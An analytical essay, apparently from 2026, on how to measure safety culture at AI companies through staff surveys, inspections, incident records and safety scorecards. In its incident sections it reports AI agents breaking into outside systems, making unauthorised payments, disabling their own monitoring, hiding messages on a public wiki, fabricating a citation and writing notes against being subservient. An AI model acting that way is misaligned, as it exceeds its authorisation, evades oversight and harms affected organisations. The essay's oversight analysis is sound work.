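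AIWI says that it will publish a report, but also that "we do not compare or rank companies". This is partly to encourage honest answers, since employees could try to influence a ranking by praising their own company or criticizing a competitor. Respondents also don't have to name their employer. This is a sensible protection for people on small teams, but it means that AIWI could not produce a reliable ranking even if it later decided to.

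AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies without finding out who they are. It recruits through channels it considers trustworthy, includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes suspicious responses. It also monitors how people move through the form. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page but mentions monitoring "metadata on survey completion" in its FAQ. It may mean identifying data in the first case and the pattern of answers in the second, but the apparent contradiction might deter employees who worry about being identified.

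Respondents to AIWI's survey choose themselves, as signatories of an open letter do. People with a concern are more likely to spend ten minutes on a survey from a whistleblowing charity, and people who are frightened may not trust it. These effects work in opposite directions, and AIWI can't estimate the size of either because it has no list of everyone it could have reached. The survey should be more useful for learning what stops people from speaking up than how many people are held back.

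### The claim that 82% of AI workers stay quiet

In October 2026 the technology site Tech.co reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) attributes the figure to a study that Movchan Agency published on its own blog. Of those surveyed, 54% said they had kept quiet more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

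A reader of such a figure first needs to know who the "AI workers" were. Someone who builds customer-service chatbots for a bank works in AI but doesn't see how Anthropic or Google DeepMind handles safety. The reader also needs to know how the agency found its respondents, how many there were, and whether the agency or a client paid for the survey. Without those details, the figure can't support any claim about frontier AI companies.

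The headline also mentions only safety, but the survey question was broader. According to Mousicos, it was about staying quiet over a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. An engineer who, for that reason, said nothing when a sales manager exaggerated a product's accuracy would count among the 82%.

The question also seems to cover a person's whole time in the job, and rare events accumulate. If somebody has a 6.9% chance of keeping quiet in any given month, the chance that they do so at least once in two years is:

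1 − 0.931²⁴ ≈ 82%

On the same assumption, about 50% would keep quiet more than once, close to the 54% in the study. The results could therefore look roughly like this if everyone in a workforce held back about once every 14 months. Whether that is alarming depends on what they held back.

For a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in other industries, such as consulting, finance and the media. About 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. The questions and samples differ, so the similarity to 82% may be a coincidence. But if most office workers everywhere would say yes, a similar result at AI companies is weak evidence that they are unusual, and weaker evidence of which is worst.

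In the agency's survey, 72% of respondents also said they would personally support a pause in developing AI's capabilities, yet fewer than 10% of staff at any major company signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for less. Supporting a pause in a survey is easier than signing a public letter, but the two groups may also have little in common.

### Surveys that companies run themselves

Large technology companies regularly survey their own staff, and results sometimes leak. In early 2019, Bloomberg reported that in Google's annual survey, Googlegeist, the share of employees who had confidence in Sundar Pichai and his team to lead the company in future had dropped from 92% to 74% in a year. Google had just been through disputes over military work, a censored search engine for China and its handling of sexual harassment. The results clearly showed that staff were unhappy, but a question about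 confidence in leaders can't show which of these disputes they were unhappy about.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of how AI was changing its employees' work, based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews. Participants discussed their productivity and their worries about losing skills and working less with colleagues. A company that can publish these findings could also publish staff answers about safety, although it would risk more embarrassment.

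Self-assessment can be useful. In *Can a company measure its own Safety Culture?*, a 2016 paper, the risk-management company DNV GL describes how it assessed itself. It identified its main risks, defined an excellent safety culture, and then measured where it stood, using a survey alongside other analyses. This order is worth copying because a company that defines excellence after seeing its results will be tempted to define it as whatever it already does.

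Insiders can also judge their own company harshly. ISHN reports that ten of the 17 people who reviewed the Texas City refinery for BP after the explosion were senior managers from its other refineries or its headquarters, and their report was scathing. But by then 15 people had died and the company was under intense pressure to be candid. A company that runs a survey in an ordinary year can choose the questions, the date and whether anyone outside sees the answers. If it publishes results only from good years, outsiders will learn very little from them.

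### The 70% benchmark and the people who do not reply

The Future of Life Institute's description of good whistleblowing practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The institute cites no such survey in its evidence on the reporting culture of nine companies. It does send them a questionnaire about their policies, but this is addressed to each company as an institution. The institute accepts that its methods may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

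A fixed target of 70% is more demanding than the EU Code's mention of anonymous surveys. Hospital scores give a rough idea of how ambitious it is. In 2018, the average American hospital in a federal database scored 66% for open communication about safety and 47% for responding to errors without blame. By that standard, 70% would be respectable, though at a company of 5,000 it would still leave 1,500 people afraid.

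The benchmark does not specify a response rate, and this turns out to matter more than the choice of 70%. Take an invented company with 5,000 employees, of whom 300 answer the survey. If 70% of them say that they can raise concerns without fear, that is 210 people. The other 4,700 might all disagree or all agree, so the true share lies between:

Lowest: 210 / 5,000 = 4.2%

Highest: (210 + 4,700) / 5,000 = 98.2%

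If a company emails a survey to 5,000 employees and 300 choose to answer, a press release would probably give a margin of error of about five percentage points. That margin is wrong because it assumes that the 300 are a random sample of the staff and that everyone in the sample replied.

The extremes are unlikely, so it is more realistic to ask how much fear affects the decision to reply. If frightened people are half as likely as others to answer, because they don't trust the promise of anonymity, the true share who feel safe is about 54%. If they are twice as likely to answer, because they want to voice their concerns, it is about 82%. With the same 300 replies, the company would miss the benchmark badly in the first case and meet it in the second.

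A higher response rate narrows the range quickly. In every row of this table, 70% of those who replied feel able to raise concerns.

| Staff who reply, out of 5,000 | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share | Agreement among replies that would guarantee 70% of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (6%) | 4.2% | 98.2% | Impossible |
| 2,500 (50%) | 35% | 85% | Impossible |
| 4,000 (80%) | 56% | 76% | 87.5% |
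| 4,750 (95%) | 66.5% | 71.5% | 73.7% |

If only half the staff reply, a survey can't show that 70% of the whole company feels safe, even if every respondent says they do. The institute could fix this by asking for a minimum response rate of, say, 80%. Companies would then have a reason to urge staff to reply, though a manager who pushes too hard may make people nervous about what they write.

Someone can agree with the statement because they feel free to raise a concern, yet know that nobody will act on it. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach did speak up, but the response failed. A second statement, such as "when people here raise safety concerns, managers deal with them properly", would cover the response. It would also fit the finding by Beus and colleagues that management's commitment predicts injuries best.

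### A survey that would allow a comparison

Payne and He (2021) studied how organisations in the process industries use safety culture surveys, to make benchmarking possible. They wanted to know what questions each organisation asked and in which languages, whether managers or contractors answered, how many people replied and what happened to the results. Two surveys that differ on these points can't be compared by their scores alone. AI companies would therefore all need to ask the same questions in the same few weeks. Chinese and French versions would need careful checking, for example by having a second translator translate them back into English. Contractors should take part too, since they often do the testing.

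An independent administrator should run the survey, and could protect anonymity better than an employer or a public web page. Each company would supply a list of its staff. The administrator would send each person a single-use code and record which codes had been used, but store that record separately from the answers. This would stop outsiders from responding and give an exact response rate for each company. Staff would have to trust the administrator not to link the two, so a university or an established survey organisation would be a better choice than a firm that also sells services to AI companies.

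Safety staff need separate results because the rest of the company can easily drown them out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company of 5,000 has 100 safety staff. If 50% of them and 90% of everyone else say they can raise concerns without fear, the company's overall score is:

(50 + 4,410) / 5,000 = 89.2%

A company can easily pass the 70% benchmark even if half of the people most likely to discover a danger are afraid to mention it. To compare safety staff's answers across companies, all the companies would have to define safety staff in the same way. In a team of eight, a manager could probably guess who gave the one angry answer even if the results are anonymous, so the survey administrator should combine any group with fewer than about ten replies with a similar group.

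People at different companies may also have different standards. Anthropic's staff, many of whom came from the AI safety community, might give 3 out of 5 to a practice that staff elsewhere would give 5. Survey researchers can partly correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same short story about a fictional company. The story could describe managers who delay a launch by a week to repeat a doubtful test. If staff at one company consistently rate the story lower, they are harsher judges, and the administrator can adjust their other answers.

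Asking about specific events also helps. Answers to "In the past six months, have you seen anyone shorten a safety test to meet a date?" depend less on each person's standards than answers to "my company takes safety seriously". Such questions might also have revealed more about Snorre A, provided the crew still recognised shortcuts. The survey should name the hazards it means, including dangerous behaviour by models that the company uses only internally, so that staff don't take "safety" to mean only whether the chatbot is polite.

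Companies would have to agree to publication before they saw the results. Otherwise those with bad scores would withdraw, and the published results would make the industry look better than it is. The companies could share the cost of the survey, as BP paid for the Baker Panel, provided none could veto the findings. The administrator should publish the spread of answers and the response rate with every score, and interview some staff at each company to help interpret the scores.

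Getting companies to use a safety culture survey is harder than writing one. The Baker Panel's survey was public, and any company could have adapted it. Two years after the panel reported, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list about it. Most knew the panel's report and thought its lessons applied well beyond BP, but they said that few organisations had used the survey.

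## Outside inspection and the record of incidents

Some questions about AI companies can be answered from their internal files. Minutes would show how often OpenAI's leaders have rejected their safety group's advice, and personnel records would show who set the pay of the safety researchers Meta moved into product teams. Outsiders usually see only the final decision, but an inspector with access can read the messages from the days before it to learn who objected and whether anyone replied.

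Old messages are especially useful because people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. Interviews cover what nobody wrote down, provided the inspector can promise confidentiality. They also let the inspector ask people at different levels the same question. If executives say anyone can stop a launch and engineers say nobody would dare, we learn more about the culture from the disagreement than from either answer.

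When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Who selects such material affects what a reviewer can learn from it. If 2% of a company's staff know about a serious warning that managers ignored, an inspector who interviews 30 people at random has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of missing everyone who knows. With 250 interviews, the chance falls to about 0.6% (0.98²⁵⁰). Neither figure holds if the company picks the interviewees, or if the people who know are too frightened to say so.

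### What 250 interviews found at Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, to appoint a panel of experts on safety management. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and published its findings in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. An organization designation authorization lets a manufacturer's employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. About a thousand people at Boeing did this work, so they had to be willing to make decisions their employer wouldn't like.

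The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys, some by Boeing and some by two of its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with people at Boeing from the production line to the board and with the FAA staff who oversaw the company.

The FAA had accepted Boeing's safety management system in 2020, and the panel agreed that the system's procedures followed the international framework. But many employees could not say what the company's safety culture programme was for, and the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else. Boeing had opened an online reporting portal, Speak Up, in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, so a count of portal reports would have missed most of the concerns. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and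 resolved what employees told their managers. Managers who decided on pay and promotions might also have to investigate reports from their own departments.

The interviews also showed that a reorganisation had partly failed. Boeing had moved the engineers who approved designs for the FAA under new supervisors to protect them from pressure, but some of them told the panel that they hardly dealt with the new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An outsider who saw only the new organisation chart would have recorded an improvement. Outsiders could make the same mistake about any AI company that announces a new reporting line for its safety staff.

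The documents also showed that product safety determined about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonuses in 2022. In August 2023 Boeing changed the phrase "we make safety our top priority" in its safety policy to "safety is our foundation". The panel asked for figures that would show whether Boeing's measures to protect its FAA-authorised staff were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the measures.

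According to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, Boeing chief executive Dave Calhoun urged "all teammates to use their voices to speak up" in the company's response. The wording was unfortunate because the panel had observed that Boeing, whose motto for good habits was "Seek, Speak & Listen", paid attention to speaking but little or none to seeking and listening.

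Boeing arranged the panel's interviews, and some interviewees mentioned that its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Non-disclosure agreements kept proprietary information out of the report and stopped the panel from using assistants to review the documents. The panel put the burden of proof on Boeing, so missing evidence counted against the company. While the panel was working, a door plug blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The experts were not investigating particular incidents, but they wrote that the quality problems made public during that time had amplified their concerns.

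The larger limit for comparing companies is that the experts studied only Boeing, and nobody held 250 similar interviews at Airbus. Some confusion about safety programmes and some distrust of hotlines probably exist at every large manufacturer, so the report cannot show how much worse Boeing was than normal. The findings about Boeing are still much firmer than most of what we know about AI companies, because documents, surveys and interviews supported the same conclusions and management did not control the unions' surveys.

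### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal that would have auditors judge companies' cultures, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give, not how safe the company is. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they get more access to non-public information and must examine the company's risks more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out any deception that mattered. The proposal recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

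Under the proposal, auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as safety culture and governance in depth, while software monitors the models. But a sound first-level audit could still reveal almost nothing about culture. Even in a second-level audit, a company might be able to mislead its auditors about how managers treat warnings.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason for going beyond tests of models. Outside evaluators have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the procedures and norms around a model, including how the company responds when the model behaves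 worryingly. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

### METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Its first announced partner was the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how models are built, talk directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. These tasks are close to those of a safety culture inspection. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it,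 and no settled way to pay for them.

METR followed in October, on terms described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

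Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have no equity in the firm they assess. The blogger SE Gyges thinks METR fails a stricter test, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

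The staffing objection may fade, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners answer to a regulator that can compel a bank to change. Even so, a 2009 internal review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Accenture's position is more awkward than METR's in one respect, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

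METR's record gives some reassurance. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about the danger that AI might automate AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so it probably did not want a docile inspector.

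METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large product of that access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence affected. Readers can therefore see where they have to take METR's word for something, but they still can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

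Secrecy of this kind is reasonable in a study of how quickly a company does research, but it would be much less reasonable in a study of culture. An account of how a manager responded to a warning seldom helps a competitor build a better model, so heavy redactions in a culture study would be a bad sign.

### What evaluators saw at OpenAI

OpenAI has given outsiders deep access for shorter periods. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, which METR reported in March. Both exercises revealed weaknesses, which METR made public.

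METR also published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face breach, concentrating on how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. An inspector would need emails and interviews to find out what executives had done with the earlier warnings from two employees. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was one of the three safety researchers the company dismissed that autumn, for reasons that both sides dispute.

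These arrangements make Anthropic look more open than OpenAI, since six people working in the company's office can learn more than two visitors can in three weeks. But the agreements began at different times and for different purposes, and neither has yet produced a published study of how staff at different levels describe their company. Companies without a publicised inspection have not necessarily refused one. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. This will be a bigger problem for studies of culture than for tests of models, because a second team of inspectors cannot repeat the first team's conversations exactly.

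In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes AI systems that are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A company's culture usually changes more slowly, so an inspection of how it handles dissent should stay useful longer than a test of its latest model. For a fair comparison, the same team would visit several companies with the same list of questions and be free to choose whom to interview.

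### Four questions about each incident

How a company handles its own failures is evidence that doesn't depend on an inspector. A useful record of each incident includes who found it, how long the company took to disclose it, how frank its account was, and what the company changed afterwards. In the best case, a company finds the fault itself, tells the people affected within days, admits its part in it, and fixes the cause.

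OpenAI now has the longest public list of incidents. In September, researchers and journalists revealed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, before the company had said anything about it. OpenAI responded with a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases where a model does things its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case.

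By 16 October the list had 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment. OpenAI discovered this in September and disclosed it in mid-October.

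That delay has two parts. OpenAI took about ten to fourteen weeks to notice the payment, which reflects on its monitoring. It then took two to six weeks to tell the public, which reflects on its candour and on how long a proper investigation takes. For most of those nearly four months, OpenAI had not noticed the payment and so could not have been covering it up. But slow detection is also a safety problem, particularly because two employees had reportedly warned the company about poor monitoring.

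OpenAI's accounts are fairly frank. In one case, which it rated "critical", a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI disclosed that the model had repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical but carried on, and that the company's automated grader had marked some of the resulting answers as correct, so training may have rewarded the behaviour. It did not name the website. The changes it lists are substantial. It has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. Later in October it described two more cases and, unusually for a company, said it had no satisfying explanation for them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

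The latest case on the list as of 16 October dated from 6 October, so OpenAI found and published it within ten days. Detection may have become much faster since the spring, but this case is not enough to show it, because any early October incidents that OpenAI was slow to notice could not yet have been on the list. We will know only when enough time has passed for slow discoveries to appear.

An OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of about three months is too long, because the owner of a breached system needs to know quickly to secure it. How badly the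 delay reflects on OpenAI's culture depends on when the company found out. If it learned of the breach in September and told the government the next day, its monitoring failed, but if people there knew in June, they chose to withhold the information.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and had added a fourth by 9 September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic said the fault lay in a third-party evaluation environment but still called the incidents a failure of operational security. It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged that the models had discounted evidence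 that their surroundings were real. The company planned an independent review by METR, in addition to its summer pause in training and the new monitoring.

A fifth incident with a Claude model should be scored separately, if at all. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test in July with internet access deliberately switched on, and reported the result on 4 August. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real software project. The incident is evidence about the model, but it is weaker evidence about the habits of Anthropic's staff, because they were not running the test. Anthropic later called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is blunter language than most companies use about their own products.

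Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's case involved three companies. Confirming an incident is better than denying it but less informative than disclosing it unprompted, because a company may confirm only what a journalist or a victim already knows.

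| Case | Who found or first reported it | Time to disclosure | Frankness | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | Poor: researchers and journalists | Not scored | Good: admitted that its reporting was ad hoc | Good: new disclosure framework |
| OpenAI, 19 published cases | Mixed: OpenAI, but often months late | Mixed: two to six weeks after discovery in the wallet case | Good: describes its own grading faults, but left a victim unnamed | Good: less internet access, wider monitoring |
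| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Not scored | Poor: about three months before the government knew | Not scored | Not scored |
| Anthropic, four break-ins | Good: Anthropic reported them | Not scored | Good: admitted security and alignment failures | Good: stronger monitoring, paused some training |
| Meta and Google, break-ins | Not scored | Not scored | Fair: both confirmed them | Not scored |

The scores support the modest conclusion that by the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic were both describing their failures in unusual detail and making costly changes. Both were under heavy pressure from lawmakers and the press by then, so we would expect some candour even from a company with a weak culture. The scores also suggest that OpenAI was slow to notice what its models were doing in the spring and early summer, but they do not show that Anthropic was quicker.

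### Why nineteen can be better than four

It would be easy to turn these disclosures into a league table, with 19 cases for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and none for a company that has published nothing. The number of disclosed incidents rises when a company has more failures, but also when it searches harder for them and when it is more honest about what it finds. Three invented companies could all publish the same number:

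| Company | Failures in a year | Share it finds | Share of those it discloses | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and open | 20 | 95% | 100% | 19 |
| Average | 95 | 40% | 50% | 19 |
| Careless | 380 | 10% | 50% | 19 |

A fourth company with 400 failures that found 5% of them and disclosed one in twenty would publish a single incident and come top.

The real counts also cover different things. Anthropic's four are all break-ins to outside systems. OpenAI's list includes break-ins, but also a model that made up a web citation because its instructions required one. A single case can also cover many events. OpenAI counts as one case the 27 notes from a training run in which an unreleased version of its Astra model wrote instructions to itself not to be subservient to humans. If OpenAI had listed every note separately, its total would have more than doubled without any change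 in its models or its culture. A company that runs ten times as many agents will also have more incidents at the same failure rate. OpenAI points out that the industry has no common standard for reporting misalignment.

A better measure would estimate how many incidents a company leaves out. Suppose outsiders independently discover ten incidents at a company, and it had already published four of them. This suggests that the company publishes about 40% of its incidents, so if it has published 19, the true total would be roughly 19 / 0.4 ≈ 48. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But outsiders find only incidents that leave traces outside the company, and the company has the most reason to disclose those, so the 40% figure is probably too high. An embedded evaluator could do better by reading a random sample of the company's internal logs and checking how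 many of the incidents in it the company had published.

The EU Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. This can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because the deadline never begins for a company that remains unaware. Regulators who care about culture would want to know how hard a company searches, as well as how promptly it reports.

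### What the Federal Trade Commission could learn

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, which invited evaluators cannot do. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

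The commission is using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices. Investigating deception is useful for assessing safety culture because it requires comparing what a company told the public with what it was doing, much as Schein recommended. The documents could show when OpenAI first knew about the Medicare breach, and whether Anthropic's own pause had already begun on 19 August, when the company was saying that it did not need one like OpenAI's. Executives who testify under oath have a strong reason to answer such questions truthfully.

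The public may not learn the answers, because the FTC generally keeps the material it collects confidential and many of its investigations end without any action. If it brings a case, its complaint will present the worst facts it found and thinks it can prove. Companies that settle usually admit no wrongdoing, but a settlement can require them to accept independent assessments for years, as the FTC has often required after privacy failures. A complaint against one company would also provide little information about its rivals unless the FTC had investigated all of them equally thoroughly.

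A subpoena is not evidence of a weak safety culture either. Anthropic and OpenAI had published more about their incidents than most of their competitors, which gave the commission more to ask about. If disclosing incidents mainly leads to subpoenas, companies' lawyers will advise them to disclose less, and the next year's incident lists will look better even if safety has not improved.

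## Scorecards that rank the companies

A scorecard reduces many pieces of public evidence about a company to one grade or percentage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* ranks nine companies this way, SaferAI rates written safety frameworks, and a smaller website, AI Lab Watch, covers some of the same topics. The ranking depends on what the scorers count, how much weight they give each item, and what they do when a company has published nothing.

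### From 37 indicators to one grade

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute chose 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). It chose nine companies, mainly based on how capable their models were. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

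The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides which matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in governance makes up 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4%, of the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing about 1.7%.

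The indicator closest to safety culture is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", one of the four governance indicators. The rest of the score depends mostly on published documents, research and model test results. The institute admits that its method may undervalue safety culture and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
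|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its tables but a C+ in its text. OpenAI scored 2.28, and a C+ is worth 2.3 on the institute's scale. The other companies' grades imply that a score must reach a grade's value to earn it. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, gets a C+ even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). By that rule OpenAI's grade is a C, which is also what Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The scores are safer to use than the letter grades, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C despite being 0.27 apart,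 while another 0.02 would have given OpenAI the same grade as Anthropic.

Some of the gaps between companies' scores are too small to mean anything. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose four reviewers graded each of the six domains. If one of them had raised one grade for Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+, its overall score would have gone up by 0.3 / (4 × 6) ≈ 0.013, enough to overtake Z.ai. Suppose also that a reviewer's grade is typically 0.7 points away from what a very large panel would give, and that these errors are independent. The typical error in an overall score is 0.7 / √24 ≈ 0.14, and the typical error in the gap between two companies is about 0.2. On those assumptions, Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is probably real, and Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta almost certainly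 is.

### Whistleblowing policies on paper

The institute's staff scored the whistleblowing policies, and the reviewers saw the scores before grading. The staff rated 29 items from 0 to 10, based on international standards such as the EU's whistleblowing directive, and used survey answers as well as public documents. They sorted the items into five groups and averaged the group scores.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
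|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The order of the top three depends on how the scores are averaged. If we add up the 29 item scores, Google gets 171 points out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169. (All four of Google's items on AI safety are printed as 10, so its group score of 9 may be a mistake.) These figures don't show that any one of the three has a better policy than the others.

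The scores for individual items are more informative. OpenAI scored 10 both for acknowledging a report within seven days and for giving the reporter feedback within three months, while Anthropic scored 0 for both. Anthropic was the only one of the four to score for a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter write to each other. But it scored 0 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, for which OpenAI and Google scored 10. None of the nine companies scored anything for monitoring retaliation after an investigation ends or for measuring whether its system works. Without such measurements, a company may not know whether its staff trust the channel.

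The reviewers also looked at how companies had behaved and, according to the Future of Life Institute, found that the whistleblowing track record at companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud was "not consistent with" the policy. The sharpest contrast was at Meta, which scored 10 for its list of forbidden kinds of retaliation but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Meta had also scored 0 on whether its policy states that such agreements can't prevent people from raising safety concerns, a weakness that was visible in the detailed scores but not in the average of 4.7.

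### Evidence on reporting culture stops in June

For the reporting culture indicator, the institute's staff compiled a short record of each company from press reports, court cases and company statements. None of the records includes a staff survey that meets the institute's 70% benchmark.

Anthropic's record includes giving up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, endorsing California's SB 53, and having no publicly known retaliation cases. Giving up the clauses changed what former employees could say. Endorsing SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, is closer to an espoused value, though it may have annoyed other companies.

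Google's record includes the cases of a saleswoman who reported her manager's behaviour and lost all her claims at a British tribunal, and a former Google Cloud director who is suing over his supervisor's conduct. Neither dispute concerned AI safety, and a parent company with about 190,000 employees will have some cases like these every year. Mistral has far fewer people who could sue it. The reviewers could allow for this difference in size, but the institute didn't give them the number of cases per employee.

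The institute also counts having few leaks to the press as good practice, because it suggests that staff can resolve problems internally. But staff who fear their employer also leak little, so the number of leaks would need to be read alongside some measure of whether staff use the internal channels. Counts of resignations or internal reports are ambiguous in the same way.

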